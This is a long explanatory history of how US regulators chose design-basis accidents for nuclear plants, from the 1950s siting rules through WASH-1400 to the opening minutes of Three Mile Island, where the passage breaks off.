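# Design-basis accidents in nuclear power regulation, from Three Mile Island to Fukushima

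## What a design-basis accident is

A design-basis accident is a hypothetical accident that a nuclear plant must be able to survive without a harmful release of radioactivity. Regulators choose these accidents in advance, and a company applying for a licence must show, by a prescribed analysis, that its plant would survive each one. Two real accidents fell outside the set in different ways. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in 1979, part of a reactor core melted after a small leak. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, in 2011, a tsunami cut the power and three cores melted. Regulators changed their rules after each. In the 2020s, AI companies and legislators began writing similar lists of dangers that developers must test for. The nuclear record is one of the few long enough to show how well such a list works over time.

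The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its glossary entry *Design-basis accident*, defines the term as a postulated accident that a facility must withstand without losing the structures, systems and components that public health and safety depend on. "Postulated" means that engineers assume the accident happens and do not have to explain its cause or estimate how often it would occur.

### Decay heat

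A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods can stop the reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay. Touran (2011), an explainer by a nuclear engineer, puts this decay heat at 6 to 7 percent of full power just after shutdown and below 1 percent within a day. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives nearly the same figures in an example where a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70 megawatts at the moment of shutdown, about 20 within the first hour and about 10 within the first day. The decline is much slower after that.

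A large power reactor makes around 3,000 megawatts of heat to deliver 1,000 megawatts of electricity. A day after shutdown, it still produces about one percent of that heat, some 30 megawatts. That is enough to boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second, or nearly 50 tonnes an hour. Operators cannot switch this heat off, so keeping a shut-down reactor safe mostly means getting water to the fuel and carrying the heat away for days and weeks, with pumps and valves that usually need electricity.

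### The barriers, and the system that protects them

Three barriers separate the radioactive material from the public. The first is the cladding, the thin metal tubes (a zirconium alloy in most reactors) that hold the uranium pellets. The second is the coolant boundary, which consists of the reactor vessel and everything connected to it that holds the cooling water under pressure. *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), defines this boundary to include the system's safety and relief valves along with the pipes and pumps. The third is the containment, the thick building around the whole reactor system.

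An appendix to the American licensing rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, sets standards for the fuel, the coolant boundary and the containment. Criterion 10 requires the fuel to be protected against damage during normal operation and ordinary upsets, Criterion 14 requires an extremely low probability of leaks or rupture in the coolant boundary, and Criterion 16 requires a containment that is "essentially leak-tight".

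This approach, which engineers call defense in depth, uses several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. Besides the physical barriers, these layers include careful construction and operation, automatic safety systems, and emergency planning in case the barriers fail. The layers may not be fully independent, however, because a long enough loss of cooling can damage all three barriers, one after another. If water stops reaching the fuel, the cladding overheats and begins to react with steam, which releases more heat and produces hydrogen. The steam raises the pressure in the containment, and the hydrogen can burn there.

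Much nuclear regulation concerns the loss-of-coolant accident, in which water escapes through a break or a stuck valve faster than the plant's ordinary makeup pumps can replace it. The emergency core cooling system, which exists for this case, usually combines several kinds of equipment because a reactor loses pressure at different rates depending on the size of the hole. After a small break, the pressure stays high for a long time, and only high-pressure pumps can push water in against it. After a large break, the pressure falls quickly, and low-pressure pumps can deliver far more water. Many plants also have tanks of water under compressed nitrogen, which empty into the reactor without a pump when its pressure falls.

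### How engineers analyze one

Design-basis accidents come from a short list. *Accidents and Transients*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has long criticized the industry, gives three typical examples: rupture of the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel, sudden ejection of a control rod, and seizure of the largest pump that circulates water through the core. None of these is likely to happen in a given plant's lifetime. Regulations separately cover upsets that engineers expect at least once in that time, such as a turbine trip or the loss of all power from the grid. The requirements for these are stricter, since the fuel should remain undamaged.

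For a broken pipe, the analyst assumes that the largest pipe in the cooling circuit breaks completely in two and that water pours from both ends. eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* also requires the applicant to calculate breaks of other sizes and in different places, enough of them to be confident of having found the worst.

The analyst then assumes that outside power fails, so the pumps have to run on the plant's own emergency generators. This assumption comes from Criterion 17, which requires on-site power alone to be sufficient to cool the core in a postulated accident. The analyst also assumes the failure of one component, whichever does the most harm. If that component is a generator, every pump it feeds is lost too, and half of the emergency cooling may be gone before the first water arrives.

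The analysis of a design-basis accident gives credit only to safety-grade equipment. An ordinary pump gets no credit, even if it would probably be running and would help a great deal. The inputs are also conservative, with decay heat at the high end of the plausible range and pump flow at the low end. For the emergency cooling calculation, the regulation allows either a model with prescribed features, set out in an appendix to the rules, or a realistic model whose user must estimate the uncertainties and show a high probability of staying within the limits.

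The last step is a comparison with fixed numbers. For emergency cooling there are five tests:

- The cladding must not get hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).
- Oxidation must nowhere consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness.
- The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
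- Cooling must continue for as long as the decay heat requires.

The fourth criterion is the one that matters physically. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), an Idaho National Laboratory history of these rules, concludes that regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for it. A temperature is much easier to calculate than the shape of a damaged core.

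In practice the margins can be thin. For the worst break at Palo Verde, in Arizona, the plant's safety report of June 2007 gave a peak cladding temperature of 2,110 °F, which is 90 °F below the limit. If an operator finds an error in its model that changes the calculated peak by more than 50 °F, the rule requires it to report the error within 30 days and propose a schedule for fixing it.

Under this procedure, two engineers with the same inputs should reach the same conclusion, a regulator can check the work, and the combined pessimistic assumptions compensate for much of the uncertainty about how a real accident would unfold. But those assumptions apply only to the accident that somebody chose to analyze. A plant may have generous margins against a broken pipe and poor ones against a long loss of power, and the pipe calculation would not reveal that weakness.

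### From the list to the equipment

The choice of design-basis accidents also affects which parts of a plant the regulations class as "safety-related." Under the definition in the eCFR, a structure, system or component is safety-related if the plant relies on it, during and after design-basis events, to keep the coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to limit the radiation that people off the site would receive.

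A safety-related pump must meet stricter requirements than an ordinary one. The accident analysis determines its required flow. Under the General Design Criteria, its maker must work to quality standards that match its importance, and the operator must keep records for the life of the plant. The pump has to work in the heat, steam and flying debris of the accident it is meant to stop, and after an earthquake or flood of a stated size. The criteria also require designers to make the main safety systems testable, so that operators can find a failed pump or relay before they need it.

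The size of the earthquake or flood is a choice. NRC's *Design-basis phenomena* uses the term for natural events that a plant must withstand. Criterion 2 requires designers to start from the worst event in the historical record for the site and its surroundings, then add margin because that record is short and inaccurate. Builders place walls, doors and generators according to the resulting number, such as a water height.

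If no design-basis accident requires a particular gauge or valve, the plant's owner may buy it to ordinary commercial standards, place it where a flood could reach it and test it less often. Operators may still depend on it in a real emergency, so omitting an accident from the design basis can leave them with less reliable equipment.

### The single-failure criterion and shared causes

The single-failure criterion requires a safety system to do its job even if any one component fails in addition to the postulated accident. Designers meet it with redundancy, such as two pumps that can each carry the whole load.

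How much does the second pump buy? Suppose that each pump fails once in 100 demands, and that the failures have nothing to do with each other. Both then fail together once in 100 × 100 demands, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that 5 percent of each pump's failures come from something that disables the other pump as well: a flood in the room they share, a maintenance crew making the same mistake twice, a bad batch of parts. This is common-cause failure. The chance of losing both pumps becomes

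0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.0006

or roughly 1 in 1,700, about six times worse than before. The 5 percent is an assumption for the sake of the example, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figure. Most of the danger now sits in the first term, and more pumps of the same kind do not touch it. With a third identical pump, the independent calculation promises one failure in a million. If the shared causes disable all three, the true figure is about 1 in 2,000, hardly better than with two.

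A backup pump offers better protection if it has a different design from the first, sits in another room, and runs on another source of power. The General Design Criteria require such differences in some cases. Criterion 26 requires a reactor to have two independent means of controlling the chain reaction that work on different principles. Criterion 22 requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical" in the protection system, which consists of the sensors and logic that detect trouble and start the safety equipment.

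In principle, the single-failure criterion covers shared causes, because the legal definition counts several failures from one occurrence as a single failure. A flood that disables both pumps is therefore one failure, and the design should survive it. But an analyst can only apply the criterion to occurrences that he or she has thought of. The drafters' introduction lists matters still awaiting suitable requirements, including the possibility of "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in the protection and reactivity control systems. That sentence was still in the text that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026.

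### Deterministic analysis and probabilistic risk assessment

The analysis described so far is deterministic. An analyst chooses an accident, assumes bad conditions, and tries to show that the plant survives. The result is yes or no, and the calculation does not include the accident's likelihood.

In probabilistic risk assessment, by contrast, the analyst tries to list every way an accident could start, estimates how often each would occur, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safety system in turn fails to respond. Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and that its two emergency generators fail as often as the pumps above. It would then lose all its alternating-current power about once in 34,000 years of operation. If its largest pipe breaks once in 100,000 years, a break together with the failure of both emergency pumps would happen about once in 170 million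 years. These frequencies are invented, but real assessments commonly show that a dramatic accident may contribute very little to the risk, while an ordinary event that happens every couple of decades may contribute a lot.

Risk assessment also has weak points. Data on rare failures are sparse, and the estimate for shared causes can change the result severalfold, as it did in the pump example. Like the deterministic list, risk assessment omits accident sequences that nobody has imagined. American regulators have mostly used the two approaches together, giving priority to the deterministic rules. Risk assessment is largely complementary under the established licensing rules, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear*, but it is central under Part 53, an optional route to a licence that the NRC approved in March 2026.

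### "Beyond design basis" does not mean impossible

Anything more severe or less likely than the chosen accidents is beyond the design basis. The NRC's glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes these as possible accident sequences that designers did not fully consider because they were judged too unlikely. Analysts still study some of them to learn what a design could withstand.

Station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power from both the grid and the emergency generators, is close to the boundary of the design basis. The General Design Criteria treat loss of the grid as an upset expected at least once in a plant's life. Losing the generators as well takes the plant beyond its design basis, because the single-failure criterion allows for one generator failing but assumes that the other starts. In the example above, the estimated chance of both generators failing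 is 1 in 10,000 if their failures are treated as independent and 1 in 1,700 if shared causes are included. Whether station blackout seems remote enough to exclude from the design basis therefore depends partly on how analysts treat shared causes.

The glossary entry gives no number for "too unlikely". A rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would do so by sorting events by how often their initiating causes occur (NRC, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, 2026). The officials and engineers who drew up the original American list, from the late 1950s on, relied mainly on judgment.

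## How American regulators chose the accidents, 1957–1978

### Distance, containment and WASH-740

The first American safety rule for reactors was to build them far from people. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over regulation in 1975, appointed a committee of outside experts to review the hazards of its own reactors. Those reactors had no containment buildings. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes the formula the committee had by 1948 for the land to keep clear around each one. The radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed that half the radioactive material would escape in a cloud, and it accepted a dose of 300 roentgens at the boundary, enough to kill some of the people exposed. For a large modern plant, with about 3,000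 megawatts of heat, the radius would be about 17 miles.

Utilities wanted plants near their customers because long transmission lines are expensive, and containment offered a way to build them there. In the 1950s, General Electric's designers enclosed a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell, and almost all later American power reactors had some kind of containment structure. But nobody could decide how strong the building should be, or how much closer to people it would allow a plant to be built, without first deciding what accident it had to contain.

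In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory made an early estimate of how bad a reactor accident could be, for a debate in Congress over who would pay for the damage. The proposed Price-Anderson Act would have the government cover part of it, and General Electric had warned that it would stop work on a plant at Dresden, Illinois, if the bill failed. Brookhaven's report, WASH-740, assumed a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, about 30 miles from a major city, that had been running for 180 days. If the containment held, the public would lose little beyond the cost of evacuation. If half of all the fission products (the radioactive fragments of split atoms) escaped, the harm would depend on the weather and the size of the particles. For that case WASH-740 estimated between zero and 3,400 deaths, up to 43,000 injuries, and property damage of between $500,000 and about $7 billion.

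WASH-740 also reported experts' estimates of the chance of a major release outside the containment. Some experts refused to give one, because a number would suggest knowledge they did not have. The others put the chance at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year. The highest estimate was 10,000 times the lowest, and WASH-740 said such figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Critics of nuclear power kept quoting the report's figure of 3,400 deaths, and the AEC had no defensible probability to cite alongside it.

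An update in the mid-1960s made this worse, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Reactors had grown, which raised the estimated death toll in the worst case to perhaps 45,000. A contractor working from scanty operating data could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With the 1,000 reactors that planners then imagined, that could mean up to two major accidents a year. A second method gave probabilities so small that the regulatory staff called them useless. The AEC did not publish the update.

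### The maximum credible accident

Regulators had to choose an accident without knowing how likely any accident was. Assuming the worst conceivable accident would have required reactors to be hundreds of miles from any city, while assuming that the safety equipment always worked and that nobody had overlooked anything would have allowed them anywhere. Regulators compromised on the maximum credible accident, the forerunner of the design-basis accident. The AEC defined it as the accident, starting from a single equipment failure or operating error, that would release the most radioactive material and whose consequences no other credible accident would exceed.

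This definition excludes a leak followed by an unrelated valve failure and an operator mistake, however likely that combination is. Mazuzan and Walker also report that the search frustrated the regulators, who could never be sure they had considered every accident.

For water-cooled reactors, regulators settled on the complete rupture of a large cooling pipe. They assumed that all the water flashes to steam and escapes, that the fuel melts, and that part of its radioactivity enters the containment, which stays intact.

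Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's hazards staff, used this accident to work out how far reactors should be from the public. His staff assumed that all the noble gases in the fuel, half the halogens (the group that includes iodine) and 1 percent of the solids would reach the air inside the containment, and that the building would leak 0.1 percent a day. They could then calculate the dose to a person outside from the weather and the distance. The plant's owner had to control the land out to the point where a person would receive 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid in two hours (a rem is a unit of radiation dose). Beyond that lay a zone of low population, and the same dose limits applied to a person who stayed at its outer edge for the entire accident. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least a third farther from the reactor than that edge.

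Some of these numbers had little basis. The 25 rem was an accepted emergency limit for radiation workers, but no accepted limit existed for the thyroid, and Mazuzan and Walker describe the 300 rem as completely arbitrary. The AEC's advisory committee worried that printed figures would acquire an authority they did not deserve. Manufacturers and utilities thought the draft gave too much weight to distance and too little to safety equipment. Beck answered that the existing practice, in which officials judged each site separately and published no guidelines, was worse. The AEC made concessions to both groups by describing the result as a guide, moving the sample calculation into a separate technical paper, and putting reactor design first among the factors to consider. It approved the rule in March 1962. The final text dropped the phrase "maximum credible accident" but kept the release of radioactivity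 that the phrase implied.

When the staff applied the method to plants that the AEC had already accepted, it mostly reproduced the earlier decisions. For Dresden, the method required a controlled area half a mile in radius, the same as the plant had. For Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, it required 0.48 miles. The plant had only 0.3, but the staff excused the difference because it had a double containment. This agreement is weak evidence that the rule was right, because its drafters knew the earlier decisions and were trying to write down the practice behind them.

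### Why the large pipe break became the reference accident

A broken pipe suited the regulators' purpose because it begins with a single failure, as their definition required. It empties the reactor faster than a smaller leak, so it seemed to make the heaviest demands on the containment and, later, on the emergency pumps. An engineer can also specify the break completely and then calculate its consequences.

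A rupture of the reactor vessel itself was the one larger failure conceivable. In 1965 Commonwealth Edison, the utility that owned Dresden, applied to build a much bigger second reactor there, and members of the advisory committee asked what would happen if its vessel broke. Walker (1992) reports in *Containing the Atom* that a General Electric representative told them the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one. In November the committee wrote to Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, that a major rupture was very unlikely but that the industry should improve the inspection of vessels and look for designs that could survive one. The industry was furious. One anonymous representative complained that companies always had to prove their case while the committee could "just think, opine".

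The AEC acted on half of this advice. It tightened the standards for making and inspecting vessels, but did little about designs that could survive a rupture. Vessel failure stayed off the list of design-basis accidents because good workmanship was supposed to prevent it, so the largest break a designer had to consider was in the largest pipe. Some in the industry thought even that was excessive. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on safety research, told regulators in 1968 that pipes did not break instantaneously in two.

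Such an unrealistic accident is a reasonable test of how fast the pumps can replace lost water, but a plant that can survive it can't necessarily survive anything smaller, as its defenders usually argue. A small leak can be harder to handle because it leaves the reactor at high pressure, where the big low-pressure pumps are no use, and the operators may have hours in which to make good or bad decisions. An analyst who looks only for the largest hole would miss these problems.

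### The China syndrome

In 1966 Commonwealth Edison applied for a third reactor at Dresden, identical to the second, which already had its construction permit. Theos Thompson, a member of the advisory committee, expected the review to be very easy. But in June the committee asked what would happen if the core melted, and neither the utility nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer. The same question held up a second reactor at Indian Point.

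In small plants, experts had trusted the containment to hold even if molten fuel went through the bottom of the vessel. The new plants produced far more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment in proportion. A molten core might melt through the vessel and the concrete floor and sink into the ground, a scenario named the "China syndrome" after the joke that the core was on its way to China. It might also set off a steam or chemical explosion that broke the building open.

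The 1962 siting rule had assumed that the core would melt and the containment would stay intact in the same accident. The containment was supposed to work whatever happened inside it. For large reactors, this was no longer safe to assume, because a long loss of cooling could make the containment fail as well.

Some members of the advisory committee wanted a more robust containment and more diverse safety systems. General Electric wanted to make emergency cooling so reliable that the core would not melt, and to design the containment assuming that the cooling would work. Wellock quotes a General Electric executive, Robert Richards, on the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment. Beck replied that the company did not see the value of independent lines of defense that differed in kind and purpose.

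The AEC refused to relax the containment rules in exchange for better cooling, but from then on it put most of its effort into cooling. This was more practical because no manufacturer had a proven way to hold a molten core. Westinghouse offered to install a water-cooled "core catcher" under the new Indian Point reactor but did not rely on it, whereas General Electric could add another cooling system to its Dresden design at once. The regulatory staff also thought a melted core combined with failed cooling was too improbable to be urgent. Utilities were ordering reactors faster than ever, and Walker writes that the AEC feared long licensing delays and extra costs that would help coal.

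The committee approved both plants and had meant to send Seaborg a strongly worded letter on core melting at the same time. The draft called for better emergency cooling and for ways to withstand a core melt if that cooling failed, with both highly developed within two years. At a meeting in September 1966, the AEC's commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back. Seaborg feared it would harm the industry and proposed a task force instead. The committee agreed, though some members protested that they had approved the plants on the understanding that the letter would go out.

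William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory chaired the task force, and six of his eleven colleagues came from industry. Its October 1967 report was the first official public acknowledgment that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach the containment. The task force judged the existing emergency cooling systems adequate and recommended more research. It proposed only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could cope with a molten core, although the committee had cared most about this subject. The AEC's press release did not indicate what the report contained.

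Drafts of the General Design Criteria show the same change. According to Wellock, the 1965 draft had about two dozen criteria, one of which required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft had 70, and required only a "substantial margin" in that case. In 1965 the single-failure criterion had covered only the protection system and control rod faults. The 1967 draft extended it to electric power, decay heat removal, and the cooling of the core and the containment.

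Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, later described how the argument for reactor safety changed in 1966. Until then, experts could argue that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant. Afterwards they had to argue that a disaster was possible but too unlikely to worry about, and the AEC had no reliable way to calculate that probability.

### The emergency-cooling tests and hearings

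Public safety now depended on equipment that nobody had tested under realistic conditions. The AEC was building a small test reactor in Idaho, and in 1967 it changed the reactor's purpose from studying an unchecked loss of coolant to testing whether emergency cooling worked. The project ran late because the contractor managed it badly, the new purpose required a redesign, and the AEC was moving research money to the breeder, a type of reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. By early 1970 the AEC did not expect the decisive tests to start until late 1974.

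Smaller experiments gave the first results. In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho heated a model core electrically, let the water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real plant, and the model had one cooling loop where real plants have two to four, so the water had fewer ways round the break. Because of these differences, the experiment did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant, but it did show that the calculations behind the licences had missed something, since nobody had predicted the result.

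Tests at Oak Ridge also raised doubts about the fuel. Manufacturers said the cladding would not fail below 2,700 °F and would swell by no more than 60 percent. The Oak Ridge researchers found that it could swell by more than 100 percent, which might block the channels that carry cooling water, and that it could become brittle at lower temperatures than the manufacturers said. If brittle cladding shatters, the core can collapse into a heap that water cannot cool.

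Stephen Hanauer, the AEC's senior technical adviser on regulation, led a group that reviewed the problem. He learned that the researchers had taken the Idaho model apart to build a better one, and that eight of the twelve people doing that work would lose their jobs without more money.

The AEC held public hearings on emergency cooling from January 1972 into 1973, and opponents accused the agency of silencing a staff witness who disagreed with it. The hearings led to the limits described in the previous section, including 2,200 °F for cladding temperature, 17 percent for cladding oxidation and 1 percent for hydrogen. The temperature limit is 500 °F below the figure that manufacturers had defended. Oxidation is limited because the reaction with steam also makes the cladding brittle.

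Critics thus won a stricter and more explicit rule, along with a public record of how little the experts knew. But the hearings concerned how well a plant must cope with a loss-of-coolant accident, not whether the list of design-basis accidents should include other kinds.

### Accidents that the list left out

General Electric had already raised that question during the China syndrome debate. It argued that the AEC's chosen accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones, and that analysts should study the full range of accidents and estimate the likelihood of each. The company was right about the small mishaps, though it also hoped that such an analysis would justify less demanding containment.

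F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, reached a similar view in 1967 without the commercial motive. He thought the choice of design-basis accidents was arbitrary and proposed replacing it with a graph. The graph plots how often an accident would happen against how much iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid, it would release. A designer plots every accident sequence as a point, and each point must lie below a limit line. If the line kept the expected harm constant, an accident ten times larger would have to be ten times rarer. Farmer believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so his line required large accidents to be rarer still.

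Farmer's method has no category of "incredible" accidents that a designer may ignore. A small leak that happens often could matter as much as a large break that almost never happens. But every point needs a frequency, and Hanauer gave good reasons to doubt that anyone could supply one. Analysts could not be sure that they had considered every kind of failure, that their models matched real accidents, or that they had enough data on how often parts fail.

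In a dispute that began in 1969, estimates of how often a reactor would fail to shut down differed widely. Every nuclear plant has an upset, such as a loss of the water supply to its steam generators, perhaps once a year, and the control rods are then supposed to shut the reactor down. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, estimated that the rods would fail to do so about once in 1,000 demands. With 1,000 reactors, that would mean one such accident every year. His estimate included common-cause failures, in which a single fault disables several components. This had happened at a reactor in West Germany, where a manufacturing defect disabled the shutdown relays.

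General Electric estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 400 trillion. If that were right, a fleet of 1,000 reactors with one upset a year each would go about 400 billion years before its first failure. No experience could support such a number. It can come only from multiplying many small probabilities and leaving out common causes such as the West German defect. Hanauer called the estimate "nonsense". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and Epler's figure falls in the middle of that range.

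The argument led the AEC staff to write down an informal numerical goal for the first time. The chance of a major accident was to be no more than one in a million per reactor-year, and the chance of any single type no more than one in ten million. These goals were impossible to check by observation. To be 95 percent confident that an accident happens less than once in ten million reactor-years, regulators would need about 30 million reactor-years without one, or 30,000 years with 1,000 reactors. They did not settle the failure-to-shut-down question until they issued a rule in 1984.

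Two real accidents in these years also began in ways that the list did not cover. In October 1966, two of the 103 fuel assemblies partly melted at the Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan, a small breeder reactor. Its designers had added pieces of zirconium to separate and spread out molten fuel after a hypothetical loss of coolant, and two of these pieces had come loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The plant was too different from ordinary reactors for the AEC to learn much about their cooling from it, but the accident shows that a device meant for a postulated accident can cause a real one.

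The second accident was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. A worker using a candle to check for air leaks ignited the foam seal around cables that passed through a wall. Cables belonging to supposedly independent safety systems ran close together there, and the fire disabled the emergency core cooling of one reactor. Operators kept its core covered with ordinary pumps that a design-basis analysis would not have counted on. No pipe had broken, and the backups required by the single-failure criterion did not help because the same fire disabled them along with the main equipment.

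### WASH-1400

By then the AEC had commissioned a study that applied Farmer's approach on a much larger scale. The agency's reasons were mostly political. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska had asked for the unpublished update of WASH-740, and the AEC refused him but promised a new study. In 1971 a federal court ordered the agency to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental statements. The Environmental Protection Agency was also pressing it to explain why it treated the worst accidents as impossible. Several commissioners hoped that a study that included probabilities would bury WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey was less hopeful and said he was against the study if it showed a single death.

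The AEC chose Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work, and Saul Levine of its own staff ran it day to day. Nearly 60 people took part. The newly created NRC published the final report, *The Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), in October 1975.

Its main innovation was to join two kinds of diagram. One of them, the event tree, starts with something going wrong, such as a small pipe break, and then branches in two at each safety function in turn, depending on whether that function works. With four functions, such as reactor shutdown, electric power, pumps and containment, the tree has up to 16 outcomes, some harmless and some disastrous.

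A fault tree works backward from each "no". It breaks a failure, such as that of the emergency pumps, into smaller failures, joined by "and" where all of them must happen and by "or" where any one is enough. Engineers had developed this method for ballistic missiles in the early 1960s. In the earlier example, the two pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands if their failures are independent. If an "or" adds an operator who wrongly switches off both pumps once in 1,000 accidents, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000, and 10 of those 11 come from the operator. These numbers are invented, but a fault tree has to include the operator somewhere, whereas the single-failure criterion draws attention mainly to the pumps.

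The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path, then estimated how much radioactivity would escape, where the weather would carry it, and how many people it would harm.

In May 1973, before doing much of this work, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects, which was what they expected. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have about one core melt every 17 years. The analysts found that most such accidents would do much less harm outside the plant than WASH-740 had led people to fear.

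The large pipe break, the main focus of 15 years of regulation, turned out to contribute little to the risk. Small breaks, ordinary upsets, human error, common-cause failures and station blackout contributed much more. The large-break rules may still have been useful, since a plant built to survive such a break should seldom melt down because of one. But a plant could meet every rule and still have most of its risk come from events that the rules barely covered. Bartel (2016) reports in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history, that Levine soon compared the regulations with the findings and concluded that some rules were too strict and others inadequate.

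The report analyzed only two reactors but applied the results to the whole industry. Its executive summary compared the risk of reactors with that of airplane crashes and natural disasters, as if analysts knew these risks equally well. In 1977 Representative Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee that held hearings on the study, told the NRC that its presentation had misled people about how certain the conclusions were. The NRC appointed seven experts, led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the study.

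Lewis's group reported in September 1978. It praised the study's method, urged the NRC to use it, and agreed that regulators had paid too little attention to small breaks, ordinary upsets and human error. It also found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, assumed unrealistically good evacuations, failed to treat fires, earthquakes and human error properly, and considered only plants running at full power. Robert Budnitz, a member of the group, said in a 2015 lecture that the study had missed no important accident sequence. That seems generous, since his own group had criticized the study's handling of fires and earthquakes.

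In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and warned against using the absolute values of the risks uncritically. The agency still credited the study with important insights, but newspapers reported that it had disowned the work. An overall figure such as 1 in 17,000 depends on every estimate in the chain and could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The finding that small breaks mattered more than large ones was more reliable, because the difference was large and the reasons for it were easy to follow. The NRC did not write that finding into its rules until after the accident at Three Mile Island two months later.

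## Three Mile Island: a small leak and the operators' response, 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island, on a river island near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 in the plant's second reactor, which had been in commercial service for about three months. Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactor, and a local utility, Metropolitan Edison, ran it. It was a pressurized water reactor, which has two separate circuits of water. In the primary circuit, water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi) carries heat from the fuel to the steam generators without boiling. There it heats the water in the second circuit, which boils, and the steam drives the turbine. If the second circuit stops taking heat away, the primary water heats up and expands within seconds.

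Two official inquiries reconstructed the accident. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, which reported in October 1979. The NRC hired a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, whose group reported in January 1980. Most of what is known about events in the control room comes from the two inquiries' interviews and records.

### The first eight minutes

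At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, most likely because water had got into an air line and made valves close while workers were trying to clear a blockage in the purification equipment. The turbine shut down as designed, and three emergency pumps started up to replace the lost flow. But a valve on each of the two emergency supply lines was closed, probably because nobody had reopened it after a test two days earlier, so no water reached the steam generators. Fourteen seconds in, an operator saw that the emergency pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and the Kemeny Commission never learned why he missed the other.

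Pressure in the primary circuit rose, and after 3 seconds a relief valve opened to let off steam, as intended. After 8 seconds the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. After 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.

The plant now had a very small loss-of-coolant accident. The opening in the valve was about one square inch. The break in the licensing analysis was in the largest pipe, which was 36 inches across, and would have made an opening about 2,000 times larger.

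Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had dropped to about 1,600 psi, and two high-pressure pumps of the emergency core cooling system started automatically. Together they delivered about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, more than the plant was losing. About two and a half minutes later, the operators shut one of them off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

At eight minutes an operator found the closed valves on the emergency feedwater lines and opened them. The Kemeny Commission concluded that this delay had no significant effect on the outcome, although it distracted the crew. Cutting back the high-pressure pumps had a far greater effect. An hour and a half later, the shutdown fuel was still producing a little over 30 megawatts of heat, enough to boil about 14 kilograms of water a second. A flow of 100 gallons a minute is about 6 kilograms a second,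 whereas the two pumps at full flow would have supplied more than 60.

### Why the pressurizer read full

The operators cut the flow because they thought the reactor had too much water. They were judging by the water level in the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to one of the main pipes. In normal operation, water fills the lower part of the tank and steam fills the top. The steam cushions changes in pressure when the water expands or contracts. The rest of the primary circuit is completely full of water, so a partly full pressurizer was taken to mean that everything below it was full. For that reason, the plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself.

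That inference holds only while the water elsewhere stays liquid. Water boils at nearly 650 °F under normal operating pressure, but at about 1,350 psi it boils at about 580 °F, roughly the temperature of the water in the reactor after shutdown. The pressure fell that far about five and a half minutes into the accident, and steam began to form in the reactor and the main pipes. The steam took up about 14 times the volume of the water it came from, so it pushed the remaining water into the pressurizer. The leaking relief valve was at the top of the pressurizer, so water from the rest of the circuit also flowed up toward the opening. The gauge therefore rose while the reactor was losing water. If the same hole had been in one of the main pipes, the level would have fallen at first, as the operators' instructions for a leak told them to expect.

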